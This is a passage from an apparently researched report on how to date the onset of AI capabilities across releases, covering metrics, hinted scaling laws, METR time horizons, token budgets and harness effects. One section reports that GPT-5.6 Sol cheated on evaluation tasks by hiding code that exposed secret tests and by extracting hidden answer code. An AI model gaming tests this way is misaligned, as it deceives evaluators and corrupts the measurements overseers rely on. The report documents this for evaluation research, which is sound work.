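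Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether the scoring rule creates the jump, using snapshots of models saved during training. They used MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Besides accuracy, they measured the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. All three began to improve only once the model's loss in pre-training (its initial training on large amounts of text) fell below a threshold. They therefore propose defining an ability as emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

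This is evidence that a threshold can remain even with a continuous metric. It helps less with dating a capability, because developers of commercial models seldom publish a loss, and losses measured on different text are not comparable. Performance may also rise gradually after the loss passes the threshold, so there need not be a jump between two releases.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey from 2025, and several experimental papers conclude that finer metrics smooth some jumps and leave others. Some thresholds come from a network's structure. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval task that requires a minimum number of layers at a given difficulty. Below that number, no metric can reveal an ability to solve it. This proves that real thresholds exist, but the result concerns one constructed task and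 doesn't show that they explain the jumps between commercial releases. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in continuous measurements taken inside small models. Zhao and colleagues found that training runs differing only in their random starting point can split into two clusters, even when the score is a continuous loss.

A separate objection is that the mathematics is correct but matters little to anyone who needs the finished result. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, and a program that almost compiles does not run. For these users, a rise from 3% to 35% in exact matches is a large gain, however smoothly the accuracy per token improved. Schaeffer and colleagues allow that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and say they know of no study of whether human judgement has thresholds of its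 own. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets their argument as a claim that unpredictability is no longer a reason to call an ability emergent if a different metric makes the improvement predictable. Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists do not think the work by Schaeffer and colleagues fully dispels emergence.

The two sides are largely answering different questions about when a capability appeared. An all-or-nothing score gives the date when models first produced usable results, while a continuous score shows whether earlier models were already approaching that point. Evidence of earlier progress can make the date less surprising, but doesn't change it.

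### Measuring progress below the floor

Checking answer probabilities takes the least compute of any way to detect progress among models that score zero. The tester looks up the probability that a model assigns to a known correct answer, so a single pass can reveal even a 0.1% chance of an exact match. The method requires access to those probabilities, which sellers of online models may withhold. It also assumes that a model likely to write the reference answer is likely to write any correct answer.

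The second assumption can fail badly on hard problems. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) studied seven models that each solved less than 1% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and another seven that each solved 3% or less of a set from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions. Within each group, it ranked the models by the probability they gave to reference solutions and compared that ranking with their true order, established from at least 1,024 attempts per problem. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.33 for AIME and −0.05 for Humanity's Last Exam.

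PassUntil, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the all-or-nothing rule and samples answers to each problem until one passes. At a success rate of $p$, the first pass takes $1/p$ attempts on average, or 1,000 for a rate of 0.1%. A single pass gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. If it comes on attempt 1,000, the 95% interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.37%, so a useful estimate needs several passes or many problems.

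The calculation assumes that attempts at a problem are independent and that the grader never accepts a wrong answer, because a false pass would end the sampling just as a real one does. Cost is also an obstacle on long tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that each attempt by a frontier model at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network exercises costs $3,000 to $5,000, so 1,000 attempts would cost $3 million to $5 million.

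Repeated sampling can also change what a test measures. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked their models by the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, agreement with the ranking by average accuracy fell from 0.62 at 5 attempts to 0.05 at 50. One model may solve a few problems reliably while another solves many problems rarely, and the data don't determine which is more capable.

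Hints make each problem easier by a controlled amount. Van Adrichem and colleagues either show the model the first part of a worked solution or show the whole solution with some words masked. In a third method, a stronger model influences the choice of each token. They found that accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and that help acts much like extra scale. The core of their law is

$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3),$$

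where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $C$ is the logarithm of training compute or model size, $H$ is the hint level, and the $\beta$s are fitted numbers. One unit of hint is then worth $\beta_2/\beta_1$ units of $C$. Small models with hints trace out the part of the curve that larger models reach unaided, and setting $H$ to zero gives a forecast for the original test. The full version adds a ceiling and a floor at which the score stays flat.

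The researchers' clearest test used Delphi, a series of models trained with 12 different compute budgets, on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Without hints, every model below $10^{22}$ FLOPs solved at most 2% of the problems. When the researchers showed the models half the words of each solution, every model from $9 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs upwards scored above 7%. The models differed over a thousandfold increase in compute, even though their scores without hints looked flat.

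Van Adrichem and colleagues introduce a way to forecast the original score from models that mostly fail the original test. Using the stronger-model method and only models trained with up to $10^{20}$ FLOPs, they predicted the accuracy of a $10^{23}$-FLOP model to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. A conventional curve fitted to the same models missed by 13 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. In one extreme case, the conventional fit to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% for a larger one that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

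The forecast assumes that scale substitutes for hints at a constant rate, even down to no hint, and that the larger model continues the same training recipe. The method also requires worked solutions or a stronger model. Of the five model families the researchers studied, only Delphi was built for such comparisons. With only one training run at each compute budget, the average error of Delphi's forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Successive commercial releases rarely share a recipe, so the law may not predict when the next one will reach a given threshold.

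Hints can still help compare releases that score near zero. In the ranking experiment, which mixed model families, one hinted attempt per problem ordered the models about as well as five or six unhinted ones. In the invented series, hints could show whether C came closer to success than A, though both scored zero. Hints that reveal too much can make the ranking less reliable. On AIME, it became much worse when the models saw the whole solution. A success with hints does not count as an onset, because the model has not yet done the task alone.

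### Steps and completion on The Last Ones

Milestone scores give credit for each step that a model completes in a long task. The total measures progress only if the steps lie on the way to the goal and it makes sense to add them up. A model that completes many easy steps but always stops at the same hard one may be no nearer to finishing than a model from a year earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute's exercise The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, in the institute's first evaluation of that model. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, averaged 16 steps. The onset is April 2026 if the criterion is finishing the exercise, but would be February 2026 at the latest if the criterion were averaging half the steps.

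Earlier models may have had fewer chances to finish. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports on five attempts each by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one in the first evaluation. Five failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%, and the difference between 0 of 5 and 3 of 10 is not significant in an exact test. Completion therefore identifies the first model seen to finish, but these results are weak evidence that Opus 4.6 could not.

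The average of 16 steps also leaves open whether Opus 4.6 could ever complete all 32. If all the steps are equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, an average of 16 requires a success rate of about 95.3% per step. A model with that rate would finish 22% of its attempts and would fail five attempts in a row about 30% of the time. If Opus 4.6 instead always completed 16 steps and could never do the seventeenth, its average would be the same but it would never finish. To distinguish these cases, a reader needs the number of steps completed in each attempt.

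Every model released up to March 2026 scored zero on completions, but their average step counts differed, and one got halfway on average. McFadyen and colleagues judge that Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the three models between it and Mythos Preview were still gaining steps when their token budgets ran out. The newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average, but below the full 32 steps.

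## Re-running older models on the same task

Developers change their tests, prompts and budgets between releases, so the scores they publish at launch are often not comparable. Re-running older models on the same task removes those differences, but it costs more than collecting published scores. Developers have also withdrawn some of the models that matter most for the early dates.

### Designing the comparison

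Almost every choice in a re-run can change the estimated onset date, so the researcher should make them all before seeing any results. A careful design has six steps.

1. State the onset criterion, such as "the first release to solve half the tasks, averaged over all attempts".
2. Fix the tasks, the grader, the prompts, the tools and the token budget, which is the amount of text a model may read and produce.
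3. Choose the releases by a rule, such as every flagship model from three developers, and write down each release date with its source.
4. Record the exact identifier of each model and the day of the test.
5. Run each model several times on each task and keep the full transcripts.
6. Decide how to score runs that crash, exhaust the budget or cheat.

The identifier matters because a product name can cover several models. OpenAI introduced GPT-4 Turbo as a preview in November 2023 and released a finished version in April 2024. On the longer software tasks in METR's time-horizon study, Kwa and colleagues measured a 30% success rate for the November preview and 23% for the model they list as GPT-4 Turbo. If a table listed only "GPT-4 Turbo", readers couldn't tell which release date or score applied.

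Some tuning is unavoidable because a model may fail only by misreading a tool's format. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of measurements, describes a way to keep this tuning from biasing the results. METR's staff choose the harness, the software around the model, using a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each of a separate set of test tasks, check whether it had enough tokens, and review suspicious runs by hand. This takes at least one to two weeks per model. A larger token budget or another harness might still give a different date.

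### Four OpenAI models on business cases

Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) carried out a simple re-run in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*. They drew 615 questions from 238 business-school cases and turned each instructor's solution into a checklist. Every model received the full case and the question in a single prompt, with no tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded all the answers.

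To measure progress over time, the researchers tested four OpenAI models. They chose this family because they could still reliably access all four. The standard score, the average share of checklist items that an answer satisfies, was 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo, 80.7% for GPT-4.1, 84.9% for GPT-5 and 87.2% for GPT-5.4. The complete-answer score, which counts only answers that satisfy the whole checklist, rose from 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo to 47.6% for GPT-5.4.

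These two scores give very different onset dates for the same answers. If the criterion is a standard score of 50%, GPT-4 Turbo passes, so the ability appeared at an unknown date no later than that model's release. None of the four models reaches a complete-answer score of 50%. Patel and colleagues later tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, which scored 50.9%. Its 95% interval runs from 47.3% to 54.8%, so that pass is uncertain.

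Choosing models by availability also leaves gaps between release dates. With a passing score of 75%, GPT-4 Turbo fails and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released a year later, passes. OpenAI released GPT-4o and o1 in between, and either might have passed first.

Even on a fixed test, newer models may have had more exposure to the answers, because their training data may include material published after the older models were finished. Patel and colleagues found no verbatim copies of the cases in several large public collections of training text, but they could not inspect OpenAI's private data. Scores rose by almost the same amount on cases about fictional firms (23.0 points) as on cases about real ones (23.4 points), which is some evidence that the gains did not come mainly from newer models containing more information about particular companies.

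### When the release date is wrong

An accurate score with the wrong release date still gives the wrong onset. Patel and colleagues cite a 2026 paper for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, but OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. A reader who took the date from the citation could easily place GPT-5 in January 2026. If the criterion is 84% on the standard score, GPT-5 is the first of the four models to meet it, so this mistake would make the onset five months late.

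The error would also change the apparent pace of progress.

| Step | Gain in standard score | Points per month, GPT-5 in August 2025 | Points per month, GPT-5 in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) to GPT-5 | 4.2 | 1.05 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 2.3 | 0.33 | 1.15 |

With the correct date, progress slows after GPT-5, as Patel and colleagues report, but the wrong date makes it appear to speed up. In a study of several developers, the error could also lead researchers to credit the wrong company, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, between the two dates.

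A model may be measured weeks after its release, so the measurement date is also a poor substitute for the release date. METR added Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its chart on 4 April 2025, more than five weeks after Anthropic released the model. METR also warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. As of May 2026, METR had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. An onset date read from the chart can only come from a model that METR has measured.

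### How METR put GPT-2 and o3 on one scale

Kwa and colleagues used three sets of tasks. HCAST has software tasks that take a person between a minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench has machine-learning research tasks rated at eight hours. Early models scored zero on both, so the researchers wrote a third set, SWAA, of one-step tasks for those models. They wrote 71 tasks without running any model on them, then dropped five that more than one human tester had failed.

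| Model tested | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | 0% (assumed) | 0% (assumed) |
| GPT-3 (substitute) | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 (substitute) | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% | 7% |
| o3 | – | 65% | 40% |

Judged on RE-Bench alone, these models seem to make no progress for years and then improve suddenly. SWAA shows large gains from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 but leaves almost no room to show progress after that. If we date the ability to the first model that reaches 50%, it appeared with GPT-3 in 2020 on SWAA and with o1 in late 2024 on HCAST. No model in the table reaches 50% on RE-Bench.

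The time horizon combines the three sets. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve relating the chance of success to human task time, choosing the 50% horizon and the steepness $\beta$ that best fit the model's passes and failures. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. Each task in a group of $n$ similar tasks gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so that large groups don't dominate the result.

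A 50% horizon avoids the floor because the tester can estimate it from tasks that a model passes about half the time. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2's horizon at 2 seconds. Their 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86. On a curve with those values, GPT-2 has a 9% chance of passing a 30-second task and a 0.16% chance of passing a one-hour task. A tester would need about 1,900 attempts at one-hour tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, whereas a few dozen short tasks are enough to show that GPT-2 can do some of them.

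Some of the short tasks, however, are multiple-choice questions with a 25% chance of a correct guess, which the curve ignores. If all of them were multiple-choice, GPT-2's 40% would mean that it knew the answers to only 20% and guessed on the rest. Kwa and colleagues say that ignoring guesses affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Multiplying the human time for a task by a given factor may not always raise its difficulty for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's tasks and let difficulty vary freely with human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If onset dates for tasks in the 2-to-30-minute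 range are close together, this could reflect the tasks' similar difficulty more than rapid progress.

### Models that no longer exist

Kwa and colleagues ran davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in 2023, as substitutes for the withdrawn GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. If davinci-002 can do something that the original GPT-3 could not, plotting its result at GPT-3's 2020 date may date the capability as much as three years too early. A researcher can test OpenAI's claim that the two models are equivalent by running the substitute on a public benchmark for which the original's score survives.

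GPT-2 was still available, but it could not hold enough text to work with METR's agent software. Kwa and colleagues assumed that it would score zero on HCAST and RE-Bench because the far more capable model they used in place of GPT-3 did. The assumption is reasonable, and they found that removing these zeros had a negligible effect on their other results. But because the zeros were assumed, they should not count as failed tests in an argument about when an ability appeared.

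When METR revised its test, it published new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models with old ones (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to the software, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. METR did manage to run an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew those models.

To calculate the trend since 2019, METR combined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with its new ones. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because both trends use the same three earliest data points.

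### Revising the test moves the dates

In Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It also changed the definition or estimated length of 53 other tasks and moved to a new testing platform. The platform change accounted for a relatively small share of the changes in the estimates.

| Model | Original 50% horizon (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
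|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The revision erased almost all of the apparent improvement between the two versions of GPT-4. It can also change an onset date. If the criterion is a two-hour horizon, the first model to meet it under the original estimates is GPT-5, from August 2025. Under the new estimates it is o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and which exceeds the threshold by one minute. In a separate comparison of the two platforms, METR gives o3 a horizon of 119 minutes with the new tasks and the new platform, which would return the onset to August. The 95% interval for o3 runs from 74 to 201 minutes, so the data cannot establish whether o3 met the criterion.

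The new tasks raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but people had completed only five of those under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the rest. Frontier models in 2025 mostly had horizons of one to four hours, a range that contained just 14 tasks according to *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay on the website LessWrong.

In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting procedure had penalized large values of $\beta$, which made all the curves too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, and a flatter curve can match that high success rate only if its 50% point moves to longer tasks. The error therefore tended to make strong models' horizons too long and weak models' too short. The correction lowered recent models'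 50% horizons by up to 20%. For a model on the trend since 2023, in which horizons double every 131 days according to Time Horizon 1.1, a 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress.

Even after the correction, better performance can produce a shorter estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, although it failed a few very easy tasks. When METR changed all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. The failures had flattened the fitted curve, and a steeper curve crosses 50% success at a shorter task length. METR also tried a range of other reasonable curves, and their estimates for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5.

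The choice of tasks matters even more. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on five public RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those five tasks. Writing for METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors said that many people overstate the precision of its measurements. A 12-hour horizon is good evidence that a model can do much longer tasks than one with a 4-minute horizon, but poor evidence about which of two models released a few months apart reached 10 hours first.

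### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard harness. In some runs, the model hid code in its trial submissions that exposed the task's secret tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depends almost entirely on how it scores such runs.

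| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, that is about 20 months of progress. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It believes the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, judging from other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

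There are reasonable objections to each rule. Counting a cheating run as a failure can underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if the loophole had not been there. Counting it as a success gives credit for a different skill, finding flaws in tests. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

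Dating a capability requires applying the same rule to every model. If the criterion were a 24-hour horizon, GPT-5.6 Sol would fail under METR's standard rule and pass under the other two rules.

### Theory of mind

A model can also pass a test legitimately without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. The best-known early example concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In a typical task for children, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". A child with a theory of mind predicts that someone who reads the label but cannot see inside will expect chocolate.

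In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski posted *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, which compared successive OpenAI models on theory-of-mind tasks. Models from before 2022 solved almost none. The January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70%, and the November 2022 version solved 93%. Going by these results, the ability appeared in January 2022.

Tomer Ullman replied the same month with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one alteration, he made the bag transparent, so anyone looking at it could see the popcorn. The November 2022 model still predicted that the person would expect chocolate. Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average score, because a model can pass the familiar version by repeating a pattern from its training data.

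Kosinski's final paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used a stricter test. Each of its 40 tasks had eight versions, including controls in which the person's belief was true, and a model solved a task only if it got all eight right. The November 2022 model now solved 20% of the tasks, older models solved none, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%. With a 50% criterion, the stricter test moves the onset 17 months later, from January 2022 to June 2023.

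Some of that delay comes from the scoring rule, which counts a task as solved only if the model gets every version right. A model that gets each version right 82% of the time, independently, would solve only about 20% of the tasks. This all-or-nothing rule is easier to defend here than for long calculations, because the controls are meant to catch models that always give the answer expected in a false-belief story. Even so, the final paper dates a more demanding ability than the preprint did.

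Later studies had mixed results. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, found that models did not succeed consistently across different tests and adversarial examples. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), by James Strachan and colleagues, compared GPT models and Llama 2 with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but struggled to recognise social blunders. Follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4 could often make the right inference about a blunder but tended not to commit to it. Dating success on false-belief tasks, with and without controls, is therefore more accurate than giving a single date for theory of mind.

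### Grouping releases by half-year

A single model's score can be unusually high or low because of its harness, its training data or luck. Comparing groups of models can reduce this effect. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sorts releases into half-year cohorts and uses each cohort to predict the abilities of the next. The main experiment has two target cohorts of eight models each, from late 2025 and early 2026.

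Researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations wanted to know whether a benchmark remains useful once models can solve it. They treated a question as solved if the three most capable older models all answered it correctly. For these questions, they had another AI model compare how the older and newer models reached their correct answers. They used these comparisons to predict how well the newer models would do on the unsolved questions. The average squared error was about a fifth of what it would have been if they had assumed that every newer model had the older models' average ability.

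The three-model rule would also be a cautious way to date when a capability first appeared. If each of three models has an independent 25% chance of guessing a question correctly, all three will do so only 1.6% of the time. The cohort dates depend on which models are included, though. For the later periods, the study relied mainly on models with downloadable weights, because other developers often hide their models' reasoning. Its top three may therefore be less capable than the best private models of the same half-year. Its coding and cybersecurity tests go back only to late 2025, because too few earlier models had results on them.

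Cohorts also make dates less precise. A cohort can show that models met a criterion in the second half of 2025, but not whether they did so in July or December. Most errors of a month or two in dating a model do no harm, because the model stays in the same cohort. But dating GPT-5 to January 2026 would put it in the cohort after the correct one.

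## How test conditions and training move the date

A re-run gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions can suit some models better than others. A model may fail because the test ends too soon or because the harness deletes its notes, and the ability then appears to arrive with a later release. A model may also pass because its developer trained it for that kind of question, or because its training data contained the answers. The ability may then seem to have appeared earlier than it did, or a modest improvement may look like a jump.

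Elicitation is the effort to bring out what a model can do. It covers the prompts, tools, tuning and computing budget the model gets. Weak elicitation can only hide an ability, so a test with weak elicitation gives, at best, the latest date the ability could have first appeared.

### Token budgets

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured how much the budget matters. Their main experiment tested three successive models each from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten attempts at every task, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without.

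An attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. No model can hold that much text at once, so whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary of it. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the harness ended the attempt if three or more answers in a row had the same meaning.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
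|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (hard set) | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Each gain is the score at the study's budget minus the score at the usual budget, averaged over the six models. A large increase in budget made almost no difference on HealthBench, and the two software benchmarks already had large budgets. The FrontierMath gain averaged 11.7 points but varied widely between models. It comes from only 12 problems, so it amounts to less than one and a half problems.

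Many of the curves were still rising when the models reached the token limit. The researchers called a curve flat if its final slope was below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. So were all ten models in an earlier set of runs on 71 cybersecurity challenges, which allowed 50 million tokens. Even tests with budgets this large can therefore establish only the latest possible date when some abilities first appeared.

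### What a small budget hides in newer models

McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as unlocked if a model solved it in at least two attempts. They estimated that the chance of unlocking a task of average difficulty rose from the oldest model to the newest by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the cybersecurity challenges, 25 on TerminalBench, 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, 10 on HealthBench and about 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models also solved their unlocked tasks more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench.

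Token savings were less consistent across benchmarks. The newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest to solve a cybersecurity challenge of average difficulty, but there was no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Much of the newer models' progress was on harder tasks, which can take many tokens even for a good model, so a test with a small token budget can miss it.

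Suppose an older model scores 20% with 100,000 tokens and 25% with a million, after which more tokens don't help. A newer model scores 25% with 100,000 tokens and gains 15 points for every tenfold increase. The gap between them is 5 points at 100,000 tokens and 30 points at 10 million, where they score 25% and 55%. If a model must score 50% to count as having the ability, a tester who allows 10 million tokens would date the ability to the newer model, while one who allows only 100,000 would have to wait for a later release.

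The study's evidence for this pattern is strongest in cybersecurity. The researchers measured how fast each model's score rose with extra tokens once it had begun to solve tasks, and correlated that slope with the model's release date. A correlation of 1 would mean that every newer model had a steeper slope. The correlation was 0.94 for the cybersecurity challenges and 0.60 for both FrontierMath and TerminalBench. With only six models, however, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.60 about 14% of the time. On the other three benchmarks, the correlation was weak or close to zero.

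Very small token budgets can exaggerate the gap between older and newer models. On every benchmark, newer models tended to need fewer tokens before their scores passed 5%, so a tight limit may leave an older model at zero when a newer one has already begun to score. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets across a wide range to show whether the gap depends on the budget.

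Published results often omit the test conditions needed to date a capability. Of 61 sources the researchers surveyed, 42 did not give a token budget and 28 did not say how many answers a model could submit. The study itself used one fairly simple harness, and older models might have solved some of the tasks with a better one. The researchers also warn that newer models may have been trained on the public FrontierMath problems, which could account for part of the largest gain between generations.

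### Repeated submissions and guessing

Letting models submit more than once raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The average gain from the first submission to the best total ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Some of the gain comes from models finding and correcting their own mistakes, which is part of the ability a tester wants to measure, but extra submissions also give a model more chances to guess.

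Feedback makes guessing more effective. Suppose a model has narrowed a question to five equally likely answers. Its first submission is right 20% of the time. If the harness reports each wrong answer and allows another try, the model can rule that answer out and will be right by the fifth submission. Its score rises from 20% to 100%, although it is no better at picking the correct answer without feedback.

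McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason. Repeated submission still raised scores on the remaining questions by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. Models needed 12 or 13 submissions to achieve 90% of the gain, and most of these submissions were short answers. The models may have been guessing, or they may have used each rejection to find a flaw in their reasoning. Reading the transcripts could distinguish between these explanations.

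Removing feedback does not fully solve the problem, because the study credited an attempt if any of its submissions was correct. A model could submit the right answer, replace it with a wrong one and still get credit. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro scores did not fall, while HealthBench scores fell most because models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

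Grading errors also accumulate. A grader that accepts 1% of wrong answers will accept at least one of 13 independent wrong answers 12% of the time. This matters most for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where another language model graded the answers. Splitting a budget among several attempts raised scores on both benchmarks, and a separate check found that unreliable grading did not cause these gains.

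That splitting experiment compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens. When a task counted as solved if any of the ten succeeded, the average score rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Older models generally benefited more from splitting, while GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt. A tester who replaces long attempts with many short ones may therefore date a capability to an earlier release and make the gap between generations look smaller.

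Whether a test should include feedback depends on the task. A programmer can run a program to see whether it works, and an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in succeeded. A doctor who asks a model for advice has no such way to check the answer. An onset date from a test with feedback marks when a model could first find an answer with the help of a reliable checker. This may be much earlier than when a user could trust the model's answer.

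### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported that the new model scored 62.7% on the private games with one harness and 99.9% on the same games with another. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published both scores on the same day.

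The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. Each headline score is the best of six runs at different reasoning settings, and the two harnesses' scores came from different settings.

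| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher using the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than using the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. Under a 90% criterion, the ability appears in September 2026 with the Provider Adapter and later, if ever, with the Standard harness. Astra meets a 50% criterion with both, but with the Standard harness it does so only at the higher reasoning settings.

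OpenAI had reported a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see a record of its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI benefits from higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also show a large effect.

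Comparing an older model in one harness with a newer model in another mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including its own, widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the private games. Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol in that harness, which is still a large jump, but the other 37 points of the apparent 92-point jump came from changing Astra's harness. Even if Sol's private-game score also tripled with the better settings, it would be about 23%, far below Astra's.

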